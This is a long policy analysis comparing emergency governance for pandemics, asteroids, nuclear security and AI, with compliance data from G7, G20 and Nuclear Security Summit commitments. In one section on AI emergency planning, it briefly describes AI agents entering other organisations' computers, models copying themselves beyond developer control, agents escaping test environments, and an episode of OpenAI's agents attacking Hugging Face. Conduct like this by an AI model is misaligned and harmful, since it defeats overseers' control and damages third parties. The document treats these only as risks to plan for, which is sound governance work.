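Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but did not. The following month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília, asked heads of government to help complete it. An eighth round of talks ended on 18 September, just before the UN General Assembly's high-level meeting on pandemics, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

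The General Assembly then adopted a political declaration on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. Cullinan reports that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said leaders had welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and called for negotiators to conclude the annex. The declaration shows continued political support for the subject, but calling for the annex to be concluded does not settle who must share what, or when. Leaders gave the main agreement similar encouragement at their 2023 meeting, but negotiators still missed their May 2024 deadline and needed another year.

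The next round ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and also ended without a finished annex. Countries recommitted to finishing it for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Extra time can help small delegations, which may have one or two negotiators where others have more than 20. But Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the main negotiations and was due to co-chair the annex talks, warned that when negotiations run long, the people who understand them leave (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)).

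### The effect of American absence

President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, and his government stopped taking part in the pandemic talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Amprou lists it among the political shocks that repeatedly disrupted the negotiations, though the other countries adopted the agreement without the United States.

The larger effect would come during a pandemic. American companies such as Pfizer and Moderna are among the most important vaccine makers, and they could sign contracts with WHO even if their government stayed out. But the US government would not have promised to allow the export of doses they had reserved for WHO. It would also have no duty under the agreement to share a pathogen that first appeared in the United States.

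Since late 2025, the United States has also sought its own sources of information by asking African countries to share pathogen samples under bilateral health-aid agreements. A country that depends on American aid may find it hard to refuse, and each deal weakens the African group's position that access and benefits must go together. Montreal's members could impose economic penalties on countries that stayed out. The Pandemic Agreement contains no comparable penalty, and it would be hard to design one for a country with so many of the vaccine makers.

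Even if the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, the agreement will need 60 ratifications. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 and entered into force 21 months after its adoption in 2003. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 began to spread around the world.

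## Agreeing in advance how to respond to an emergency

Treaties can take years to negotiate, but governments may have only days to respond to an emergency. They can save time by agreeing beforehand who detects the danger, what triggers an alert, who must receive it, who convenes the responders, and who may act. Governments have settled most of these questions for asteroids. For pandemics, they have a legal procedure that depends more on judgement and on countries' willingness to report. In 2024, UN members considered a general plan for any global shock but did not adopt it.

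### Two asteroid groups and three thresholds

In 2013 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space endorsed two groups to deal with asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and the specialists who calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, brings together 20 space agencies to study how to deflect an asteroid.

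The groups agreed on numerical triggers in 2017. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets them out:

| Step | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

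Most objects over 10 metres could have some effect at ground level. The 20-metre limit reflects the 2013 explosion of an object about 18 metres across over Chelyabinsk, Russia, which injured more than 1,500 people. Mission planning starts at a lower probability than preparation on the ground because a spacecraft takes years to build and launch, while an evacuation plan can wait until astronomers know roughly where the asteroid would hit.

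The 1 per cent figure is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. If the estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued at exactly 1 per cent will be false alarms. Governments can tolerate these false alarms because the early steps (a notice, extra telescope time and some studies) cost little.

### The test of early 2025

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. Three centres, at NASA, at ESA and in Italy, separately calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) records in detail what followed.

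| Date | Chance of impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | First calculations |
| 27 January 2025 | Just over 1% | The three centres agree that the asteroid has crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs |
| 30 January | 1.3% | The UN office notifies member states |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decides it is too early to recommend missions |
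| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaks |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues its final notice |

This was the first warning the network had issued outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the asteroid's size at 40–90 metres and listed the regions where it could land, from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. An impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. That would be a disaster for a city but not a global catastrophe, so the case tested the procedure but not the world's ability to cope with a much larger asteroid.

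The notice also warned that the probability of impact, though more likely to fall, might rise to tens of per cent before the asteroid went out of view. Such a rise is normal. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a strip 100 times as wide as Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of impact is then 1 per cent. If better measurements narrow the strip to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

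The agencies did not treat the thresholds as automatic triggers. The estimated size range included values on both sides of SMPAG's 50-metre limit, and on 31 January SMPAG concluded that it was too early for immediate action. It planned to decide by late April or early May, when the asteroid would become too faint to observe until 2028. The decision to wait looks sensible in hindsight. But a NASA team calculated that a reconnaissance mission would ideally have launched in December 2025, and its leader, Brent Barbee, said that nobody could currently prepare one that quickly. Starting in January would have gained three months at most, so the delay was a less serious problem than the fact that no agency has a spacecraft ready for such a mission.

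The warning system also depended on a few people. January's wildfires in California forced most of NASA's orbit analysts to evacuate, and one of them, Davide Farnocchia, continued the calculations from Idaho. The operators of the Goldstone radar in California did not learn of the asteroid's importance in time. A radar observation by 28 December might have ruled out the impact almost at once, but Borzych thinks such an observation was unlikely because the asteroid's importance was not yet clear and the operators were away for the holidays. NASA's planetary defence office commissioned his review of its own response, so his favourable overall verdict is not independent, but he lists the failings in detail.

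IAWN has since tested earlier alerts on another asteroid. It will probably need them, because two new observatories could together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. Experts disagree about how many more low-level alerts this will produce, since the same observatories may also rule out impacts sooner. If warnings increase sharply, governments may start to ignore them.

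### Who may deflect an asteroid

The asteroid groups can warn and advise, but neither can authorise a mission. An earlier proposal from the Association of Space Explorers, an organisation of astronauts, included a third group, made up of governments, to approve and oversee missions. Governments never created it. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) argues that 2024 YR4 showed the need for explicit guidance on who has the mandate to act and whose approval they need.

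A single state could already try to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. But a push that was too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another, and the state that launched the mission might be liable for the damage. If the asteroid were very large or the warning short, the only option might be a nuclear explosion, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits in space.

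SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) shows that, in October, the plan for responding to a credible threat was still a draft and the study of nuclear devices was still at the stage of collecting literature. Half of the 20 members, including the Chinese, Japanese and Russian space agencies, had no representative on the legal working group. The threat from 2024 YR4 disappeared within weeks, so governments never had to resolve these issues.

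### Pandemics: from an outbreak to a declaration

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. The latest amendments, which WHO members approved in June 2024, took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them in time. The United States rejected them, although it had started the amendment process (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). A few other countries opted out, mainly on grounds of sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025). The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, considers the rejections misguided.

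The regulations set out a series of steps:

1. Health officials who learn of an urgent event have 48 hours to assess it.
2. They consider whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.
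3. WHO can also pick up reports from other sources, such as the news media, and ask the government to confirm them.
4. WHO's director-general consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that could spread between countries and may need a coordinated response.
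5. If it is, the director-general also decides whether it amounts to a "pandemic emergency".

The amendments added the last step, which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest alert level. To qualify, a communicable disease must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid, fair and coordinated international action. Because a high risk is enough, the director-general can declare this level of alert before health systems are overwhelmed.

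During COVID-19, WHO had no formal alert level above an international emergency. It declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its expert committee had split over whether to recommend one. On 11 March it described the outbreak as a pandemic, although the word had no legal meaning under the International Health Regulations. Many governments took strong measures only after that announcement. A formal higher level should make the message clearer, but it could also encourage governments to ignore the lower one.

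These criteria set no numerical thresholds. Early in an outbreak, officials rarely know how many people have the disease or how deadly it is, so a fixed threshold could be misleading. But when the decision rests on judgement, an affected government that fears travel bans like those that followed the Omicron report can press the director-general to wait.

Even after a declaration, WHO's director-general can only recommend measures to governments. The amendments require each country to name a national authority to carry out the regulations, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. A declaration would matter more if the Pandemic Agreement enters into force, because manufacturers' promises to supply WHO would then depend on one.

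### The Emergency Platform

António Guterres first proposed the Emergency Platform in 2021 for shocks that cross the boundaries between UN agencies. A policy brief in March 2023 filled in the details, which Kosolapova, of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, summarises. The Platform would be a set of protocols, not a permanent body. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it in a severe global crisis and bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and civil society. It would run for a limited period, which he could extend.

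The brief's list of possible shocks included pandemics, major climate disasters, the release of a biological agent, large cyberattacks and serious events in space. Neither nuclear war nor AI was on the list, though a final category covered unforeseen risks.

Guterres described activation as automatic, meaning that he would not need a vote. He would first have consulted the Assembly's president, the affected countries and others, and then judged how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was. Acting without a vote would have saved time, but it also worried many governments.

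Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, describes their objections:

- Some countries in the Global South feared that the Platform could become a way to intervene in their internal affairs.
- Others expected the UN to declare a global shock only when rich countries were suffering, and to overlook problems such as debt crises that mainly hurt poor ones.
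- Some argued that the Secretary-General already had the authority he needed. If he did not, they said, governments would have to amend the UN Charter.
- Critics also said that the Platform would duplicate existing agencies, could drift into a permanent emergency and came with no new money.

Some of these objections conflict. Fixed numerical triggers would have limited the Secretary-General's discretion, but they might have missed harm to small or poor populations that barely affects global totals. In 2022 he set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without a new mandate, which gives some support to the claim that he already had enough authority. Supporters of agreeing a response in advance could reply that he had to improvise the group after the crisis began.

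Successive drafts of the Pact for the Future weakened the proposal to meet these concerns. The May 2024 draft asked the Secretary-General to "convene and operationalize emergency platforms", using the plural and lower case to show that they would not become a permanent institution. By July the text asked him only to develop protocols for doing so, and added the principle of "national ownership and consent". Hoffman predicted in early September that governments would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism, but they did not. Action 54 of the adopted Pact asks the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with member states.

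The work since then has been preparatory. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, officials had set up an internal team by April 2025 and written a short paper by June, with definitions and a map of existing mechanisms. They planned to consult member states in the last three months of that year. These steps could reduce confusion in a crisis even without a new mandate, because officials would at least know which agency does what.

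### Why the asteroid plan was easiest

| | Asteroids | Pandemics | Emergency Platform, as proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects the danger | Observatories and three orbit centres | National health officials; WHO also monitors other sources | Existing agencies |
| What triggers an alert | Numerical thresholds | The director-general's judgement under written criteria | The Secretary-General's judgement of severity, reach and complexity |
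| Whom it must reach | SMPAG and, through the UN, all states | WHO, then other states | Governments and agencies that he consults |
| Who convenes | SMPAG's chair | WHO's director-general | The Secretary-General |
| Who may act | Unsettled | Each government | Governments and agencies within their existing powers |

Under Action 54 as adopted, the last column has no new trigger and gives nobody new authority to convene.

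Asteroids are easier partly because no government can be blamed for one or hide it. Telescopes in many countries can observe the same object, and specialists who calculate its path separately should get similar answers. A country that reports an asteroid loses no trade or tourism. There is also usually plenty of time to respond. For example, 2024 YR4 gave nearly eight years' warning.

But the asteroid plan also looks successful because governments left out the hardest part, which is giving an international body the power to act. They agreed only on how to share information and study options, which costs little and doesn't threaten any country's sovereignty. The other two arrangements also leave out this power, and the dispute over the Platform suggests that a proposal to grant it would meet opposition from governments.

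In *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026) contrast the response to a 1 per cent asteroid risk with the lack of a comparable response to climate tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, which they consider a far higher risk. Tipping points are neglected, but the asteroid method would be hard to copy because climate models do not give one agreed probability of collapse and no single mission could prevent it. A warning could still start preparations, such as plans for food supplies, even if scientists disagreed about the exact odds.

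### What an AI emergency plan would need

Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system to within 1 per cent, so a plan for AI would need triggers based on observable events. For example, an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission could trigger a confidential warning to governments, and a model copying itself to machines outside its developer's control could trigger an emergency meeting. As with asteroids, the steps that would do little harm in a false alarm would come first. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 has no public trigger.

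Detecting an AI emergency would be more like detecting a pandemic than an asteroid. The developer will often see the problem first and may lose customers by reporting it, so a plan would need a legal duty to report and some outside monitoring. Warnings would also need to travel much faster than in 2025, when the asteroid warning took three days to reach UN members after the orbit centres agreed. A similar delay would have used up more than half of the five days in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

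A developer can shut down an AI model on its own servers. But if the model has spread to other companies' computers, governments would have to decide who may order a data centre abroad to disconnect it, and on what evidence. A state could abuse this power to disable a rival's systems, so other governments would want independent experts to check the evidence. They would have to choose those experts beforehand, because rivals are unlikely to agree on them during an incident.

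No single agency is clearly in charge of an emergency that affects several systems at once, such as a worldwide food shortage after a nuclear war or a super-eruption. A trigger based on effects, such as a forecast fall in the world harvest, would work whatever the cause. But someone would still have to convene the agencies and find the money, and UN humanitarian appeals already raise less than two-thirds of what they need in a typical year.

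The Secretary-General could make some progress under the weak wording of Action 54 by publishing his criteria for calling a crisis meeting, naming the officials who would attend and rehearsing the response with willing governments. SMPAG already runs regular exercises with imaginary asteroids and plans to join the next one in Montreal in May 2027. But rehearsal has limits. When SMPAG faced a real asteroid in 2025, agencies chose to wait, although the risk was much higher than the level at which they had traditionally begun planning missions in exercises.

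## Whether governments keep summit promises, and whether risk falls

A summit promise raises three separate questions: whether the government kept it, whether it would have done the same thing anyway, and whether the risk fell as a result. A government that promises to remove the bomb-grade uranium from a research reactor, and does so within two years, has kept its promise. But if it was already planning to close the reactor, the summit changed little. And if thieves can steal the same material from a less heavily guarded site in a neighbouring country, the danger may hardly have changed.

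Most published figures answer only the first question, because compliance is the easiest of the three to measure.

### How the Toronto groups score compliance

Two research groups at the University of Toronto check whether the G7 and the G20 do what their leaders promise. After each summit, analysts list the commitments, select some and search public sources for what each member has done. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The analysts convert the average score, S, to a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1).

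If six of ten members comply fully, three partly and one not at all, the average score is (6 + 0 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5, which converts to 75 per cent. This is easy to misread, because only 60 per cent of the members kept the promise in full. If all ten had started work and none had finished, the score would still be 50 per cent.

The latest final reports are the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) and the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). The long-run averages come from the G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group.

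| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments assessed | 20 of 148 | 13 of 174 |
| Average score | +0.61 (80%) | +0.40 (70%) |
| Long-run average | 78% | 71% |
| Highest-scoring members | European Union (95%) | Brazil and the European Union (92%) |
| Lowest-scoring member | Japan (65%) | United States (27%) |

### Why a high score may mean little

One objection is that the analysts choose which commitments to assess. Wu and Kaur explain that a commitment must be measurable and members must be able to comply with it to some degree within a year. These rules suit an annual report, but they favour quick tasks over slow ones such as dismantling weapons. None of the 20 G7 commitments concerned nuclear weapons, pandemics or the loss of control over AI.

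Easy promises also raise the average. G7 members scored 100 per cent on "taking actions that support biological diversity", which almost any conservation programme would satisfy. Their lowest score, 31 per cent, was for one of the few promises to produce something specific, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. The G7's average of 92 per cent on AI commitments since 2018 is not evidence that AI has become safer. The two AI commitments assessed in the latest report were about helping small businesses adopt AI and using it in energy systems.

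The scores also lack a comparison case, so they cannot show what members would have done without the summit. Canada and Brazil both scored over 90 per cent for the summits they hosted. Hosts may try harder, or they may write promises they already intended to carry out.

Even when governments keep their promises, the outcome may not improve. The G7's average compliance on climate is 74 per cent across 103 assessed commitments (*G7 France*). Yet the world's greenhouse gas emissions have risen by about half since 1990, mostly because of growth outside the G7. In a review by South Africa's presidency, G20 members' answers suggested that they thought the forum was becoming less effective, according to The Citizen's *G20@20 report*. Its latest compliance score was nonetheless close to the long-run average.

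### The Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 offer a better test, because many of the promises were specific and some of the results were physical. President Barack Obama announced the series in Prague in 2009, when he set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Terrorists lack the means to build the industrial plant needed to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but a group that stole enough of either might be able to build a crude bomb. One such bomb would fall far short of the 2023 definition of a global catastrophe, but success in preventing either is hard to measure because neither has ever happened.

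Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The organisers invited around 50 countries because they thought a meeting of almost 200 would achieve little. Each summit adopted a communiqué by consensus, with many caveats. The more useful commitments took two other forms, which the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* describes:

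- House gifts were pledges by single states. In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, and Norway promised $3.3 million to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- Gift baskets were joint pledges by groups of states, which began in 2012. In the most important one, 35 states promised in 2014 to meet the aims of the IAEA's security recommendations, which are otherwise voluntary. China joined them at the 2016 summit, and India announced just afterwards that it would too, according to Bunn (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*.

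As at the AI summits, a state could stay out of a joint pledge but could not block it. Leaders also knew they would meet again in two years, and their governments published progress reports before each meeting.

### How many pledges governments kept

Thirty countries announced 67 measures at the first Nuclear Security Summit and had completed about 80 per cent of them by the second, according to the Arms Control Association. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counted over 260 national commitments from the first three summits and reported that governments had carried out more than three-quarters of them.

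*The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counted more than 935 commitments across all four summits. The totals probably differ so much because this count includes many smaller actions that governments listed in their reports.

These figures depend heavily on governments' own reports. States rejected a common reporting form before the 2012 summit, so each decided what to include. The completion rates above are for national pledges, and the record on joint pledges, known as gift baskets, is less clear. Kutchesfahani and colleagues recorded which states had joined each gift basket but did not assess how far they had carried it out.

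The removal of material is easier to verify. According to the White House, countries removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, or diluted the uranium until it was no longer usable in a bomb. The total was enough for over 150 weapons. Operators also shut down or converted 24 reactors and isotope plants that had used highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *About NSS*. By 2018, 22 countries still had weapons-usable material, down from more than 50 at the peak.

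### How much the summits changed

The White House argued that governments would almost certainly not have done all of this without the pressure of a summit. It was judging its own initiative, but the timing of some actions supports its claim. By 2009, few states had ratified a 2005 amendment that extended the main treaty on protecting nuclear material from international transport to storage and use within countries. Over 80 more states then ratified it, and the amendment reached the number of ratifications it needed on the eve of the last summit. Japan also removed more than 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium from one research facility in time for that meeting.

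Other results owed less to the summits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. They account for only about half of the fall in the number of countries with the material, from more than 50 to 22, so the rest must have got rid of theirs earlier, through programmes that the United States and others began after the Soviet Union collapsed. Five of the 14 (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in a summit. The programmes could evidently succeed without a leader's public pledge, although the summits may have helped them get money and attention.

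Some lists of achievements also include work that was clearly already under way. The Arms Control Association's list for 2014 includes the completion of a deal that Russia and the United States had signed in 1993. Under the deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads.

The effect on risk is harder to judge. The world still has enough highly enriched uranium for more than 50,000 weapons, so the summits dealt with less than 1 per cent of the material. They left out military stocks, which make up most of it. But small amounts at civilian research centres were probably easier to steal than warheads on a guarded base, so the risk of theft may have fallen by more than the quantities suggest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What path for nuclear security beyond the 2016 summit?* observes that the effort had clearly not secured all vulnerable material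 by the time the series ended, let alone within the four years originally planned.

### After Russia left and the series ended

Most cooperation between the United States and Russia on securing nuclear material had stopped by the end of 2014, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Russia then did not attend the 2016 summit. It complained that the United States and its allies were limiting its role and that the meetings were no longer useful, according to the Hudson Institute's *Life After the Nuclear Security Summits*.

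Leaders at that last summit adopted plans for five organisations, including the UN, the IAEA and Interpol, to continue the work. Forty states also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials, whose tasks included assessing whether governments carried out their pledges.

These arrangements did not keep up the pressure on governments. Laura Holgate, who had led the American preparations for the summits, wrote in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that momentum had slowed within two years and that officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. The United States had hoped countries would bring new pledges to the IAEA's ministerial meetings, but few did. Holgate blamed Russian efforts to undermine the summits' legacy, disputes over money and disarmament, and resentment among countries that had not been invited.

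Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused further damage. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the five organisations, stopped work after the invasion. The United States and Russia had founded it together, and it had grown to 89 members. Its American-backed successor has 63 members, which do not include Russia, China or India, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026).

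The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, scores countries' nuclear security out of 100. In its *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), the sharpest declines among countries with weapons-usable material were in the United States and Russia, which together hold 79 per cent of it. The American score fell by 10 points in three years, the largest drop in the index's history, mainly because the government had weakened the independence of its nuclear regulator. Russia's score fell by seven points. According to the Initiative's *What the data shows*, Russia has also produced enough new material since 2023 for more than 300 weapons, about twice as much as the summits' participants counted as removed or diluted.

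The earlier gains have not disappeared. The number of countries with weapons-usable material is still 22, the same as in 2018. Once a country has shipped out its uranium and converted its reactor, reversing those steps is harder than abandoning a promise to cooperate or share information. The amended treaty is also still in force, and its members will hold a review conference in 2027.

### What studies of treaties have found

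Researchers can sometimes test whether an agreement changed behaviour by comparing states that joined a treaty with those that did not. In the largest review of such work, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) identified 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced theirs, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports, for instance, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour.

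Enforcement was the only feature negotiators control that seemed likely to make the weaker kinds of treaty work better, so Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise governments to include it more often. But the review also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing norms and expectations, and less through long-term legal processes, as *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* notes. Political commitments can change norms too, so the finding does not simply favour treaties over summit declarations.

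These results warrant caution, partly because states choose which treaties to join. A state may join because it has a serious problem or because it has already solved the problem, and either can distort comparisons between members and non-members. Every state has joined the ozone treaty, probably the most successful environmental agreement, so researchers have no non-members to compare, which makes it unusually hard to study this way. The enforcement result is also hard to separate from the trade result, because trade agreements are more likely than most to include penalties.

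Measurement can also mislead. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over time, so governments could appear to make no progress even as they improved, and a treaty that encouraged better reporting could seem to increase abuse. Fariss was criticising earlier human rights research, but the same errors carry over into a review that combines such studies.

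High taxes and smoking bans reduce smoking, but a country can adopt them without a treaty. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* therefore looked for the effect of the WHO's tobacco treaty itself by testing whether the trend in cigarette consumption changed after governments adopted it in 2003. It found no sign that the treaty had sped up the worldwide decline. Some governments may have acted earlier, while they were still negotiating, and this method could miss that effect.

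The other study, *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, examined a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after its adoption, most people interviewed in four rich countries said it had led to no significant change in policy. The study suggests that such agreements need incentives that match states' own interests, institutions that reward compliance or penalise failure, and well-funded groups that press for action. The nuclear summits partly provided the second of these while leaders still had to report to one another, but most of that pressure ended with the series.

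### Shallow promises or a lack of capacity

Researchers disagree about what high compliance means and why states sometimes fail to comply. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that states generally intend to keep their agreements, because governments negotiate terms that suit them and because reconsidering every obligation each time it applied would take a lot of effort. They blamed most failures on vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change a country's laws and industries. They thought penalties were usually the wrong response, and recommended monitoring progress, settling disputes about what the text meant and helping states that were struggling.

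The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance is often high because agreements require little of states. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

Suppose that ten states would each spend $1 billion on pandemic preparedness without a treaty. Treaty A requires each state to spend that amount. Treaty B requires each to spend $4 billion, but only six do, and the other four still spend $1 billion.

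| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| States that comply | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Score on the Toronto scale, if the four get −1 | +1 (100%) | +0.2 (60%) |
| Extra spending because of the treaty | None | $18 billion |

A treaty can have perfect compliance and no effect. A government that wanted a good compliance record would prefer such a treaty, so high scores for keeping vague summit promises are weak evidence of success. The vaguer safety frameworks that AI companies published after the Seoul summit have a similar problem.

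But an agreement can have high compliance without being shallow. The Montreal Protocol required real changes in many developing countries, and its combination of trade limits and aid gives both sides some support.

Some states fail to keep summit promises because they lack the capacity, and others because they lack the will. Ukraine and Mexico needed foreign help to remove their uranium, and they accepted it. Sixteen members of the amended treaty on nuclear material have still not named an authority to carry it out, in some cases plausibly because they lack trained staff. Lack of capacity cannot explain why the United States weakened its own regulator or scored only 27 per cent on its G20 commitments. Canada could also have afforded to do more before it left the Kyoto Protocol. Offering help can help show which explanation applies, because a state that refuses money and training for a task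 it promised to do probably does not want to do it.

The 2022 review supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on the value of enforcement, but its finding about norms is closer to the view of Chayes and Chayes. For catastrophic risks, the disagreement matters most when the states that need to change are also the most powerful, because these states seldom lack the capacity to comply and other states have few ways to penalise them.

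### Measuring success against rare events

No terrorist group has exploded a nuclear bomb, but this is weak evidence that the summits worked. Suppose the chance of an attack had been 1 per cent a year and the summits halved it. The chance of ten years without an attack would rise only from about 90 to 95 per cent, so a quiet decade would be likely either way. The evidence would favour the lower risk by 20 to 1 only after about 600 years without an attack. The true probabilities are unknown, and the White House itself called the likelihood of such an attack almost impossible to quantify.

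An attack would not prove that the summits had failed either, since a lower risk is still a risk. Governments therefore have to measure something that happens more often than the disaster and affects its likelihood. The following measures could help:

| Risk | Intermediate measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorism | Amount of weapons-usable material, number of sites, and results of mock attacks on them | Secret stocks; help from insiders |
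| Pandemics | Days between the first cases and the report to WHO | Whether countries can respond after the warning |
| Loss of control over AI | How often agents escape test environments, and how soon developers notice | Incidents that companies hide; more capable future systems |
| Asteroid impact | Share of large near-Earth asteroids that astronomers have found | Whether anyone can deflect one |

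The asteroid measure is the most informative, because astronomers can rule out an impact for many decades once they know an object's path. The other measures depend on assumptions about how a catastrophe would happen. For example, if thieves look for the easiest target, improving security at 40 well-guarded sites may matter less than closing a single poorly guarded site.

A single measure can also be misleading. The world's stock of highly enriched uranium fell by 6 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while several countries that reprocess nuclear fuel were adding to their plutonium. France alone has accumulated enough plutonium since 2020 for more than 4,000 weapons, although this does not mean it intends to build them.

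It is easier to check whether a country has a security rule than whether people follow it. Much of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index records whether a country requires measures such as background checks, so a country can earn full marks for a rule that its guards ignore. Realistic tests are better evidence, but only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require both threat-based evaluations and regular mock attacks. Governments also have reason to keep the results secret, since publishing them would reveal weaknesses to attackers.

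Near misses can show what the rules failed to prevent. In 2014, the year of the Hague summit, somebody sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium, shutting down a reactor and causing about €30 million in damage. Belgium had taken part in every summit up to then. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but could not find enough evidence to charge anyone. Trends in near misses are hard to interpret, however, because better monitoring will reveal more of them even if the danger is falling.

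Governments could make all three questions easier to answer if, when they first make a promise, they published what they already planned to do, the current value of the measure they hope to change, and the date by which they expect a result. Researchers could then compare the outcome with the earlier plan and with countries that made no pledge. Few governments would volunteer, probably because any that had promised only what they already planned to do would have to say so at the start.

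## Meetings of all states, of a few, or of two

The number of governments that need to meet depends on the risk. A global catastrophe would affect every country, but a few governments often control most of what could cause it. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. But the United States and China produce only about 40 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and the next pandemic could begin in almost any country.

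| | All states | A few states | Two powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | UN General Assembly; climate COPs | G7; Nuclear Security Summits | US–Soviet arms talks; US–China AI talks |
| Legitimacy | Highest, since every state has a voice | Limited to members | Lowest |
| Speed | Often years | Months or years | Sometimes days, if both leaders want a deal |
| Control over the source of the risk | Weak if the powerful states refuse to take part | Depends on who joins | High for nuclear arsenals and frontier AI, low for pandemics |
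| Usual way of failing | Deadlock or a weak text | A crucial state stays out | The two powers fall out |

### The case for each size

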